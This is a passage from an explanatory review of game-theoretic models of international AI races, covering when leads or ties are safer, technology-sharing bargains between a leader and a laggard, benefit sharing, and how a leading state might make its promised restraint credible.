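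If every team knows the others' capabilities, the outcome depends on the leader's lead over the second team, Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team could narrowly win by lowering its own safety to slightly less than s − Δ, which would be worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the fraction of a win's value that the second team loses when the leader wins instead at the same safety level. The second team prefers to let the leader win as long as s is no more than Δ/e. So the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is at least e.

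With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.4 allows a safety level of 0.8, and the risk of disaster is 20 percent. If sharing technology cut the lead to 0.1, the safety level would fall to 0.2 and the risk would rise to 80 percent. But Armstrong and colleagues also mention sharing technology as one way to reduce enmity. By their formula, sharing makes such a race safer if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead.

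In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) object that this model lets even a tiny advantage decide the race and assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. They add some luck and let the loser's AI do harm too. As in the original model, rivals cut corners when they discover they are close together and compete less when they discover they are far apart. But laggards take more risks than leaders, and the race becomes more dangerous the more the overall danger depends on the loser's behavior.

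*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022) models races between states, and the laggard's behavior is central to the model. Two states gradually learn about a new military technology, moving by chance through three levels of knowledge. At any point a state can use the most powerful version it can build, use a weaker version it understands better, or wait. At the top level of knowledge, the technology is safe and always works. Below that, choosing a more powerful version improves a state's chances in the race but raises the risk of a disaster for both sides, such as an accidental nuclear war. The payoffs are 0 for winning, −e for losing and −1 for a disaster. Since e is less than 1, both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

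If the two states are tied and waiting, each expects to lose the race half the time, for an average loss of e/2. If one tries the weaker version, it has a chance r of ending the race, including a smaller chance d of ending it in disaster. Trying reduces the state's expected loss from the race by r × e/2 but adds an expected loss of d from disaster, so both will keep waiting only if r × e is no more than 2d. In one of Stafford and colleagues' cases, d is 1 percent. If r were 13 percent, both states would wait for the safe technology as long as enmity was below about 0.15.

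A laggard has more reason to gamble because it expects to lose if it waits. But it has only a crude version of the technology, which in the same case carries an 11 percent risk of disaster at each attempt. If it caught up, it could have the same chance of winning with a 1 percent risk of disaster.

| Rivalry | What a laggard does while behind | What both do if it catches up | Safer situation |
|---|---|---|---|
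| Low enmity | Waits | Wait | No difference |
| Moderate enmity, or high enmity with a weak laggard | Waits | Use the weaker version | One state ahead |
| High enmity with a capable laggard | Gambles | Use the weaker version | A tie |

Stafford and colleagues compare the states to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are neck and neck have too much to lose by cheating, and those who are far behind give up. A runner who is only somewhat behind may still win by cutting a corner.

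In the middle row of the table, sharing technology can do harm. Dennis and colleagues note that it may draw a laggard into a race it would otherwise have avoided. In a bitter rivalry, a little help could be worse than none or a lot, because a laggard that had no hope of winning becomes able to compete but is still likely to lose. Stafford and colleagues suggest that other countries might make such a race safer by helping the laggard catch up, or by helping the leader so much that the laggard gives up. They think reducing enmity may be better, and in their model it never makes things worse.

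Sharing safety research can also backfire. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both states avoid the most powerful AI they can build if its risk of disaster is above about 20 percent. They use it at every stage of the race if the risk is below about 17 percent. A safety technique that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore make a disaster more likely overall.

Some experimental evidence suggests that competitors who fall behind take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people compete in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. The unsafe move paid more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end. Players who were behind tended to choose the unsafe move more often, and those who were ahead chose it less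 often. The researchers looked for this pattern only after the data had failed to support their preregistered hypotheses, and it was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. Whether the opponent had just made an unsafe move predicted players' choices more reliably. The players also risked only their own payoffs, not a disaster for everyone.

The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race between two identical countries, neither of which has a lead. Each chooses a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to develop AGI gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance x, less than one half, of finishing first.

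A country that accelerates alone adds (0.5 − x)(A − B) to its expected winnings. If this gain is more than c, both countries accelerate, although both would be better off if neither did. If it is less than c, mutual restraint is also stable, but each country still needs assurance that the other will hold back. Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, so that accelerating alone adds 2. Both countries accelerate if the shared cost c is 1, but they can sustain restraint if it is 3.

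In another version, AGI may take many rounds to arrive, and the countries meanwhile earn income from ordinary AI. Suppose the shared cost is 1 and each country keeps to one pace throughout. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, restraint is stable as long as it earns a country about 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50 percent, the difference has to be more than 1. Cooperation is therefore easier when AGI seems far away.

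Because the countries start out equal, the RAND model cannot show whether a lead is safer than a tie. It does show how the gap between first and second prize drives the race. If the winner had to share enough to raise B from 2 to 7, accelerating alone would add only 0.75, which is less than the cost of 1, and restraint would become possible. (*The IAEA Solution* models a related bargain, in which the leader shares discoveries while the race is still on.)

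### The argument for an American lead

The best-known advocates of a lead want to share some of AI's gains with other countries. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed an "entente strategy" in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in AI, partly by denying its adversaries advanced chips, and use that advantage to achieve military superiority. It would also offer AI's benefits to more and more countries in return for their support. Eventually its rivals would prefer accepting the same terms to continuing to compete.

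Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, puts more weight on safety in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argues that a lead of two years instead of two months would give the United States time to solve safety problems that it could not manage in a close race. He proposes that the United States offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. China would accept limits on the technology in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference in its internal affairs. The White House also wants the United States to stay ahead, and Abraham and colleagues cite its July 2025 AI plan as an example of the pressure to accelerate.

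The main objection is that the laggard can act before the lead is complete. Stafford and colleagues themselves compare their frustrated laggard's incentive to gamble early with the incentive for preventive attack. A wide lead over China would require today's narrow gap to grow, and in the power-shift model a rapidly growing gap provokes an attack. The four peaceful unequal pairs in *The War Ledger* offer little reassurance, because the gaps between them were already wide and so don't show how safe it was to create them.

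Aschenbrenner anticipates the objection, since his deal is partly meant to prevent a last desperate attempt at sabotage. But the deal is hard to time. If the United States waits until victory is certain, China will no longer be able to enforce the deal. If the United States offers it earlier, China can still enforce it, but both countries have less reason to agree. Dennis and colleagues also think a dominant United States might share some benefits with its competitors to reassure them, though they expect this to be harder politically and riskier than sharing with other countries.

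Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons weakens both sides of this dispute. If nuclear weapons will protect China whatever happens in AI, China has little reason to attack a leader that is pulling away. But the United States then also has little need for a wide AI lead to prevent a major war. The best remaining argument for a wide lead is that it gives the leader time to work on safety.

An article in Lawfare argues that a lead probably wouldn't last. Weapons developed in one country have always spread to others with the means to build them, and digital technology is easier to copy than most. If a lead is only temporary, a rival may wait for it to end. The lead would then be a poor deterrent, but the rival would also have less reason to attack.

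## The case that sharing technology buys restraint

A leader in the AI race that isn't sure of staying ahead could offer to share its lesser discoveries with the laggard if the laggard drops out. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar exchange, in which states that renounce nuclear weapons can expect help with civilian nuclear technology.

Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager modeled such a bargain between two states in *The IAEA Solution*, a 2022 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. (The IAEA is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programs and helps states run them.) They also worked on the race model in which help can tempt a laggard to compete. In that model, a laggard that catches up can use the technology however it likes, whereas in the bargain the help lasts only as long as the laggard stays out of the race.

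### The moves and the payoffs

Each state has a stock of basic AI knowledge, counted in discoveries, and the leader starts with a few more than the laggard. In each period, each state decides whether to do research, at a cost of 1. A state that does research may make a discovery and may cause an accident. Both depend on luck, so a laggard can overtake a leader that does just as much research. Accidents include misuse and dangerous effects on relations between states, and each one hurts both states, whoever caused it. At the end of the period, the state that is ahead can share some or all of its extra discoveries with the other. These carry no risk of accidents for the recipient, because the giver has already tried them out.

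Reaching transformative AI takes an unknown number of discoveries. Only a discovery that is new to both states can produce it, and each such discovery has the same chance of doing so, so the laggard must catch up before it can win. After that, the winner benefits and the loser is harmed in every later period, and neither makes any more decisions.

Each ordinary discovery also brings in a fixed income per period, forever. The leader collects all the income from a discovery that only it has, and the two states split the income equally from one that they both have. Giving away a discovery therefore transfers half its income from the leader to the laggard.

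Without a deal, both states do research until one wins or the laggard falls so far behind that it gives up. Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. Once a discovery produces transformative AI, the leader shares nothing more. No outside authority enforces this, but if the leader ever fails to share as agreed or the laggard ever does research, the deal ends for good and the race resumes.

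The leader becomes certain of winning but gives up part of its income. The laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge for free in exchange for giving up its chance of coming first. Both suffer fewer accidents, because only one of them is experimenting.

### How far behind the laggard has to be

Stafford and Trager describe a "hopeless laggard effect," in which a deal is easiest when the laggard has almost no chance of winning. It occurs only if the rewards from ordinary discoveries aren't too large.

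In the main numerical example, both states value next period's income at 0.95 times income now. Research has a 0.4 chance of producing a discovery each period, and accidents from one state's research cost each side 0.25 on average. A discovery at the frontier has a 0.1 chance of being transformative. If it is, the winner gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4.

Suppose the laggard is too far behind to ever catch up. It can still earn half the income from each discovery it makes. With these numbers, that income covers the cost of research and accidents only if a discovery yields more than about 0.33 per period. Below that figure, the laggard stops its research even if the leader shares nothing. Between about 0.33 and 0.5, the laggard would continue its research if the leader shared nothing, but the leader prefers to share its discoveries and avoid the laggard's accidents. Above 0.5, the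 leader would rather keep its discoveries and accept the accidents.

The example sets the income at 0.9, so a race is unavoidable when the gap is very large. A deal is possible if the laggard is close enough to worry the leader, but a laggard that is too close won't agree to one because it has a good chance of winning. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

| Gap in discoveries | Laggard's chance of winning if it races | What the laggard prefers | Leader's chance of losing if it stops sharing | What the leader prefers |
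|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | Race | 24% | Deal |
| 2 | 24% | Deal | 17% | Deal |
| 3 | 17% | Deal | 12% | Race |

The percentages are calculated from the numbers in the example. The leader's risk is smaller than the laggard's chance in the same row because the leader would break the deal just after a new discovery had widened its lead by one. At gaps above 3, the leader has even less reason to share.

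The deal is not very secure even at a gap of 2. By withholding one discovery, the leader would keep an extra 0.45 per period, worth 9 in total. Once the risks of a race are counted, sharing leaves it only about 0.8 better off, which is less than the cost of one period's research. If the leader were slightly more optimistic about its odds, it would withhold the discovery. Some other sets of numbers give a wider range of workable gaps, but real governments would have to judge whether they were inside that range with no agreed way to measure a discovery.

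If the harm to the loser falls from 4 to 1 per period, there is no gap at which both sides accept a deal. Because coming second is less bad, the laggard would now accept one even at a gap of 1, but the leader also has less to fear from a race. At that gap, withholding a discovery leaves the leader about 4 better off before counting the risk of losing. That risk takes away about 7 in present value when the harm is 4 per period, but less than 3 when it is 1, so the leader shares only when the harm is 4.

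So higher stakes can make restraint easier in Stafford and Trager's model. In the RAND race model, higher stakes made restraint harder, and restraint became possible when the second prize was closer to the first. High stakes also tempt the laggard to race in Stafford and Trager's model, but they help overall because the leader is the reluctant party, and fear of losing makes it willing to negotiate. This holds only if discoveries come fairly often, each has a low chance of being transformative, and ordinary AI is moderately profitable.

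The last condition may be the hardest to satisfy. If ordinary discoveries are too lucrative, there is no gap at which both sides would accept a deal. AI companies sell each improvement as they make it, long before anyone reaches transformative AI, so the leader always has a good commercial reason not to share its latest work.

### Why technology can succeed where money fails

A deal in which the leader pays the laggard to stay out of the race is hard to enforce, even though it looks simpler and safer than handing over technology. If the leader pays a lump sum, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. If the leader pays in installments, it may stop once it no longer needs the laggard's cooperation.

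Suppose an unpaid laggard would give up once the gap reached 5. The leader then has no reason to pay it from that point on. When the gap is 4, the laggard knows the leader's next discovery will end the payments, so it does better to start racing while it still has some chance. The leader foresees this, so it has no reason to keep paying at 4. The same reasoning applies at 3, and so on back to the beginning, so the two never make a deal.

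Under the technology-sharing bargain, the gap between the leader and the laggard stays the same. The laggard can therefore rejoin the race as easily after twenty discoveries as after one, so the leader has just as much reason to keep sharing. Stafford and Trager found that sharing technology succeeds and payments fail when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably far off.

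Payments can keep the laggard from racing when discoveries are rare. If the leader has a 0.4 chance of a discovery each period, the next one takes two and a half periods on average. If the chance is 0.02, it takes fifty, and the laggard may prefer that many periods of income to a race, even if it knows the income will then stop.

In some cases, only payments work. One advantage of money is that the leader can choose the amount. At a gap of 3 in the numerical example, the leader is only about 0.5 short of being willing to share, while the laggard would gain almost 6 from the deal. Something worth less than a full discovery, or a slower schedule of sharing, might satisfy both. A payment also lets the gap grow, which makes the laggard less able to rejoin the race after an unforeseen quarrel.

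Access to a system through an API resembles money in this respect. The laggard can use the technology but doesn't learn how to build it, so it becomes less able to rejoin the race as the leader advances. The leader can also withdraw access at any time. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that relies on foreign AI for its economy and public services would be vulnerable to threats to do so. They recommend controlled access because it limits misuse, but that control also takes away the laggard's means of holding the leader to the deal.

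### Cheating that the other side can't see

In the basic model, each state sees everything the other does. Stafford and Trager relaxed this assumption in two extensions, one for each side.

In the first, the laggard can do research in secret. If the research goes well, it may reach transformative AI before the leader, and if not, it still receives the leader's discoveries and falls no further behind. But it can't benefit from its secret discoveries without revealing them, and an accident would expose the research. For some parameter values, the laggard gains by cheating, and a leader that expects this refuses to share. The laggard stays honest even without monitoring when transformative AI is far off, or when accidents are likely or severe, because cheating would then take a lot of research and risk for a small chance of winning.

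In the second extension, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so it can't insist on receiving one older discovery for each new one. Instead, the leader hands over one at fixed intervals. Suppose the leader has a 0.4 chance of making a discovery each period and hands one over every three periods. It makes 1.2 discoveries per interval on average, so the gap tends to grow slowly. But in about 22 percent of intervals it makes none, and the gap shrinks. After enough bad luck, the leader has nothing left to hand over. The laggard can't tell whether the leader was unlucky or is cheating, so the race begins. Both sides are still willing to try such a deal if the chance and value of each discovery are moderate and transformative AI is unlikely to come soon.

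These results count against the claim that a deal needs perfect inspection, but they don't show that rivals could trust each other without any monitoring, since in each extension one side can still see what the other is doing. Stafford and Trager accept that real agreements would often need some way to detect large-scale cheating. They think a laggard would struggle to hide a large secret program because it would have to hire many people and buy a lot of equipment. If the leader supplied computing power over the cloud, the provider could also, as Dennis and colleagues suggest, classify what its customers are running to check that nobody uses shared capacity to train a dangerous model. Controls built into the chips might do more, but they still need a lot of research.

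Stafford and Trager also argue that a leader can't easily profit from discoveries it hides, and that a laggard that cooperates has given up the race anyway. The second point is less reassuring if the laggard wants to know how long the arrangement will last. Leading AI companies use models internally before releasing them, so a government that judged the gap between leader and laggard by products on sale would be relying on outdated information.

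### Restraint without a transfer

A shared danger may be enough to slow a race even if neither side gives the other anything. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms that each choose how fast to advance, from a complete stop to full speed. Safety research advances steadily at a slower pace. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, there is an ongoing risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and the risk may grow as the firm gets further ahead of safety research.

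The firms always race if the risk of disaster is low, and advance together at the speed of safety research if it is high. In between, either outcome can persist, depending largely on what each firm expects of the other. Suppose, for example, that racing at full speed would raise both firms' profits by 4 percent a year, that safety research moves at half that speed, and that the risk is constant once the firms are ahead of safety research. Both firms are then better off keeping pace with safety research than racing if the risk of disaster is above 2 percent a year. For restraint to last, it must also be true that neither firm would gain by pulling ahead alone.

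Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Under their terms, a leader that gets too far ahead stops and waits while the laggard catches up. This would suit a laggard better than Stafford and Trager's terms. The leader would keep its discoveries but give up its lead, which many American officials would find harder to accept than sharing some older technology.

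Secrecy undermines restraint more in this model. When firms can hide new capabilities before releasing them, a longer delay makes restraint harder to sustain, because a cheater can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. A technology-sharing bargain would face a similar problem if the laggard could do secret research for years. But if the danger is great and both sides can see it, the leader may not need to share technology to secure restraint.

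### Proposals that use sharing as an incentive

Policy proposals usually cover a wider range of benefits than Stafford and Trager's model, and often direct them to countries that couldn't compete at the frontier anyway. Dennis and colleagues list four geopolitical reasons for a leading state to share: to reward countries for adopting safety standards, to make them less likely to join a race, to improve everyone's security, and to win partners for its foreign policy. Only the second closely matches Stafford and Trager's bargain.

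The incentive to adopt safety standards is easier to create, because the recipients don't have to give up a chance at supremacy. A country with a small AI industry might worry that international rules would stop the industry from growing, but access to foreign systems could make up for that. Dennis and colleagues mention a proposal modeled on Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American program for sharing civilian nuclear technology. Under the proposal, an alliance of countries would get the benefits of AI and agree not to let high-risk models spread to non-members.

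A leader may not need to ask for anything in return when it shares technology for collective security. The United States gives other governments, including China's, data on objects in orbit so that satellites don't collide. Shared AI tools for defending computer networks or spotting epidemics could likewise protect the country that supplied them. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) argues more generally that a leader may share strategic technology unilaterally if doing so serves its own interests. Self-interest is a good reason to share, but such sharing is a poor way to obtain restraint, because a laggard that expects the help anyway has no reason to stop racing in return.

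Strategic windfall sharing is closer to a bargain with a rival. A state that expected huge gains from AI would promise part of the money and some useful technology to states behind it, to make losing the race less harmful to them. Dennis and colleagues think that if the promise were credible, a recipient might do better to invest less in its own AI and take its share than to gamble on a race that only one side can win.

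How much the leader would have to offer depends on what it asks for. A poorer country might accept cheap access to medical AI in return for adopting safety rules. China would surely want much more before it stopped developing frontier AI, and much of what it might want, such as model weights or a say over how the United States uses its systems, would give it power as well as income. The leader could reduce that danger by sharing older models, or models built for a narrow purpose. The deal could also proceed in stages, with the laggard at first pausing its program rather than dismantling it. The laggard could then still threaten to resume racing, and Stafford and Trager's bargain depends on that threat.

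Such offers can have perverse effects. If the leader shares only with rivals close enough to threaten it, as in the Goldilocks case, a more distant state has a reason to speed up its program before negotiations begin. Dennis and colleagues point out that the leader might also restrict trade in a technology that would otherwise have spread through the market, then ease the restrictions in exchange for concessions. In Stafford and Trager's model, refraining from export controls counts as sharing, so an offer of help can amount to the same thing as a threat of new controls.

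*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) describes an organization that could share the technology. This Frontier AI Collaborative would be a partnership between governments and companies that buys or develops advanced AI and makes it available to its members. The paper compares it to Gavi, which negotiates bulk purchases of vaccines for poor countries, and to the IAEA's bank of nuclear fuel. Its main purpose might be economic development, but access to its technology could also be a reward for states that regulate AI more strictly or limit its military use.

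Ho and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that a neutral group with its own advanced AI could make a race less dangerous. A state that fell behind would have less to fear if it could still use the group's systems, and no single winner would hold all the power. In Stafford and Trager's terms, the loser would be harmed less. A state that was behind would then be more willing to stay out of the race, but a leader that was sharing only because it feared losing would have less reason to continue. The group could keep providing access even if the leader no longer feared losing, but it would rely on the leader's companies for much of its technology.

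The Collaborative would also have to decide how much technology to share. AI capable enough to affect the balance between states could do serious harm if members misused or copied it, and copying is hard to prevent once many people have access. Ho and colleagues suggest excluding states likely to use the technology for non-peaceful purposes, or making membership conditional on joining a system of rules. Excluding the most dangerous states may be sensible for an aid program, but their restraint matters most in a race. Ho and colleagues say it is unclear whether the Collaborative could become powerful enough to make the world more stable without spreading dangerous systems.

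Critics fear that states would use such schemes mainly for their own advantage. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* argues that a strategy designed around American interests could concentrate power further in the United States and China and do little for the independence of other countries. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes starting from the needs of those countries. Meeting those needs and preventing a race can compete for money and computing power, because a bargain to prevent a race has to favor the few states that could take part in one, and most of the world's poor live elsewhere.

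### What the model leaves out

The bargain involves only two states. If there were two laggards, the leader would have to decide whether to share with both. If it shared with only one, the other might keep racing, and the one inside the deal could pass on what it received. Another complication is that companies, not the government, make most American discoveries. Stafford and Trager allow for private research as long as one state can control access to it, for example through export controls. But controlling what a company sells abroad is much easier than making it give trade secrets to a foreign rival.

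The model assumes that a laggard that has done no research for years can restart at once and work as fast as the leader. In reality, its engineers would find other work, its data centers would age, and its researchers might understand the leader's older discoveries less well than the people who made them. Its threat to resume the race would weaken even if the technology gap stayed the same. A practical deal might therefore have to let the laggard keep a sizable research program in related areas. Stafford and Trager accept that it could do such work if it stayed far enough from the forbidden technology, but in AI it is hard to define how far is enough.

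In the model, the leader also makes discoveries no faster as its lead grows. If AI began to do most AI research, a small lead could grow quickly and the laggard's chance of catching up would collapse. A related model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* suggests that races are usually more dangerous when small leads bring larger chances of victory. Such races would also undermine a bargain that depends on the laggard being able to catch up.

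Neither state can go to war in the model. Adding that option could strengthen or weaken the case for sharing. A laggard too far behind to win the race might still be able to sabotage the leader's data centers, which would give the leader some reason to share at gaps where Stafford and Trager find no deal. But under their bargain, the balance of power stays steady for a long time and then changes all at once when the leader reaches transformative AI. In Powell's analysis, this kind of sudden shift leads to a preventive attack. The laggard would never have to decide whether to attack just before the shift, but only because no one in the model can see it coming. If one discovery in ten is transformative, the laggard can expect about nine ordinary discoveries before the transformative one. If it learns that the chance has risen to one in two, it can expect only one, and has much less reason to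 wait.

The game ends when someone reaches transformative AI, and the laggard gets no compensation for having stayed out. It keeps the income from the discoveries it has already received. In the numerical example, nine shared discoveries would bring it about 4 per period, roughly what it then loses by coming second. This assumes the discoveries hold their value forever. If transformative AI made them obsolete, or let the leader take the income away, the laggard would have given up its chance of winning in exchange for temporary income.

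Giving the state that loses an AGI race a share of the benefits could weaken the incentive to race, according to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). In its model, two identical states decide when to deploy AGI. Deployment costs I and is safe with probability π. If deployment is safe, the first state to deploy gets 1 − S of the total value and the other gets S. If it is unsafe, both suffer the same disaster. Deploying first is better than deploying second when the AGI is worth more than I / ((1 − 2S)π). The size of the disaster doesn't affect this threshold because the disaster harms both states equally, whichever deploys.

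Suppose that deployment costs 10, has an even chance of going safely, and would otherwise cause a disaster costing each state 40.

| Loser's share of the value | A state prefers to go first if the AGI is worth more than | Deploying is profitable on average if it is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 60 |
| 0.25 | 40 | 80 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 100 |

In the model, if the loser gets nothing, states will rush to deploy an AGI worth between 20 and 60, even though this leaves even the winner worse off on average. If the loser's share is 0.4, this doesn't happen at any value of AGI. The model assumes that the loser's share is close to zero in practice. It also assumes that a state can't reduce the danger by waiting, because its rival would deploy the same risky system. This is more pessimistic than Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a leader that pauses makes both sides safer.

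Even if the prize were shared perfectly, competitors would still have some reason to hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates this reason from the race for the prize in a model of competing labs. Even when a lab's chance of getting the prize doesn't depend on its speed, the lab considers only its own share of the danger its speed creates. With two labs, each bears half of that danger, so they keep speeding up until the harm to the pair from the last month saved is twice the benefit to either lab. Compensation for the loser would therefore need to be combined with limits on speed, or with a way to make each side pay for the risk it imposes on the other.

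The laggard would also have to believe that it will receive the promised compensation. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on role-playing exercises, found that good outcomes often required an agreement protecting rival states' autonomy and values, and that a central difficulty was ensuring that the parties would honor it. Until the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage, the laggard can punish a broken promise by rejoining the race. After that, it would have to rely on the leader's restraint, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) treats as something the leader must try to prove beforehand.

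## The case that restraint must be made credible before sharing can work

A government that falls far behind in AI may worry less about its share of the gains than about what the leader could do to it. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could overthrow a rival government, dictate its policies, or take back any benefits it had shared. On this view, a laggard that could not enforce a promise to share would place no value on it without some reason to trust the leader's restraint.

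### How large a promise the laggard would need

In the earlier illustration of Powell's power-shift model, two states divide a benefit of 1 each period, a benefit one period away is worth 0.9 times the same benefit now, and fighting now is worth 3 to the laggard. Suppose the leader is about to gain such a large advantage that the laggard could win nothing by force afterwards and the leader could crush it at no cost.

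If the leader hands over all of the current benefit, the laggard gets 1. All the later benefits are worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 today, so a share s of them is worth 9s. The laggard is willing to wait if 1 + 9s is at least 3, so s must be at least 2/9, or about 22 percent.

AI might make the later benefits ten times larger, raising them to 90. If a war would prevent that growth, perhaps by destroying the chip factories, fighting is still worth 3 to the laggard. It then needs 1 + 90s to be at least 3, so about 2.2 percent of the later benefits is enough. But if the winner of a war would get the enlarged benefits, the laggard would be fighting for an even chance of 91, which is worth 45.5 − 2 = 43.5. It would then need about 47 percent of the later benefits to keep the peace.

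| Later benefits | Value of fighting now | Share needed if the laggard fully trusts the promise | Share needed if it gives the promise an even chance | Share it could enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay the same | 3 | 22% | 44% | 0 |
| Grow tenfold unless there is a war | 3 | 2.2% | 4.4% | 0 |
| Grow tenfold even if there is a war | 43.5 | 47% | 94% | 0 |

Growth can therefore make sharing more affordable without making a promise to share credible. A leader might gladly give up 2 percent of an enormous income, but the laggard would have no way to enforce the transfer.

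Growth does help if conquest would put it at risk. Suppose the enlarged benefits are worth 100 once they begin, and crushing the laggard would disrupt the leader's economy at a cost of 20. As before, the laggard could count on keeping an amount equal to that cost, here 20 percent of the benefits. It needs only 2.2 percent when war would prevent the growth. If the disruption cost only 2, the laggard could count on only 2 percent, slightly less than it needs.

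### When money can't make up for distrust

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Liam Patell of the Centre for the Governance of AI and Oliver Guest of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI made that easy. They call such a threat "trampling." Restraint in this sense concerns only how the leading country uses its power, so a restrained country might still keep all the money it makes from AI.

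In part of Patell and Guest's model, the laggard thinks there is a probability p that the leader will trample it. Compared with an undisturbed peace, the laggard would lose V if trampled and c if it fought a preventive war. It refrains from war only if p is no more than c/V. If it would lose 2 from war and 20 from being trampled, it tolerates a risk of up to 10 percent.

The model doesn't include sharing, but it is easy to add. Suppose the laggard receives a payment g only if the leader turns out to be restrained. The laggard then holds back if (1 − p)g − pV is at least −c. With the same costs, the payment has to rise steeply as trust falls.

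| Chance that the leader tramples the laggard | Promised payment needed to prevent an attack |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0 |
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 16 |
| 90% | 160 |

A generous promise can make up for a little distrust, but a laggard that expects the worst would want eighty times what a war would cost it. Payment before the power shift would count in full, because the leader couldn't withhold it later. But the leader can't pay out wealth that AI has not yet created. (Sharing technology can be self-enforcing while the race lasts, but that stops once someone has won.)

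### Why good behavior today proves little

Patell and Guest describe two reasons a rival might doubt American restraint. One, the power-shift problem, is that the United States would face very different temptations and constraints once it had a decisive advantage, so its behavior now, while other states can punish it, may be a poor guide to its behavior once they can't. A penalty that looks huge today might also look trivial to a country that AI had made many times richer.

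The type-shift problem is that intentions change. Most models of signaling assume that a state is either aggressive or restrained and stays that way, but governments lose elections, leaders change their minds, and power itself may make them more aggressive. In the example above, a laggard that was certain the present American government was restrained could still attack if it saw a 15 percent chance that the government in power at the crucial time would not be.

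Rivals may not find it reassuring that private companies build most American AI. Patell and Guest point out that the government can buy AI from these companies or work more closely with them, and that rivals may overestimate these ties. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

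### Signals an aggressive state would also send

A state can try to prove that a promise is sincere by taking on costs. Patell and Guest consider four kinds, which differ in when the state incurs them and whether its later behavior affects their size.

| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | Loss of reputation after a public pledge |
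| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | The expense of mobilizing troops |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | The upkeep of a military base abroad |
| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund if it keeps its promise | A deposit with a third party |

Suppose a preventive war would cost the leader 10, and domination would be worth 50 to an aggressive leader but nothing to a restrained one. A restrained leader would pay up to 10 to avoid the war. An aggressive leader would pay up to 60, because avoiding the war also gives it the chance to dominate. An aggressive leader would therefore pay any sunk or installment cost that a restrained one would, so the laggard learns nothing from watching the leader pay.

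Tying hands can work because it makes domination less attractive. Suppose an aggressive leader would gain 50 from domination. If breaking its promise would lose it only 5 in reputation, it will make the promise, wait, break it and come out 45 ahead. If it would lose more than 50, it will keep the promise. The laggard can then rely on the promise even though it still can't tell which kind of leader it faces. Reducible costs work the same way, except that the leader stands to lose money or property rather than reputation.

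Tying hands does reveal the leader's type in an unusual case. An aggressive leader might be so afraid of its rival catching up that it would rather fight now than be unable to use its advantage later. It would then refuse to make a binding promise, and the refusal would show that it is aggressive.

The main difficulty is finding a large enough penalty for breaking a promise. American voters might not punish a president for breaking one made to an adversary, especially if the United States seemed to gain from it. As Delaney noted, other governments could do little to punish a state with a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, because a country that could outgrow its rivals might prefer being admired to ruling as a tyrant, but they doubt this would be enough by itself.

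Many of their nearer-term proposals would make it politically harder to break a promise. For instance, the president could appoint military leaders with a record of caution, and the Defense Department could give Congress fuller reports on secret weapons derived from AI. Congress could also demand a say before any first strike, meaning a surprise attack intended to prevent retaliation.

Depending on its wording, such a law might not cover an attack by AI weapons. A war powers bill introduced in 2014, which never became law, defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was likely to last, more than a week. An attack by AI weapons might involve no soldiers and be over in a day. A covert attack could also escape scrutiny, because the president can limit notice of some covert operations to eight members of Congress. New rules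 for AI weapons also carry the risk that a nervous rival might think such weapons were about to appear.

Karl Mueller's chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues gives another reason to expect little from statements alone. Reputations change slowly, foreign governments can nearly always find something that fits their suspicions, and they will believe actions over statements when the two conflict. Mueller also thinks rewards work best when they are continuous and depend on good behavior, and when neither side would gain much by breaking the agreement.

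### Making domination impossible

Instead of making trampling harmful to itself, the leader could try to remove the option. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. The leader could guarantee that its AI systems lack dangerous abilities, such as the ability to design new superweapons, or that they would refuse to use those abilities even if the government ordered them to.

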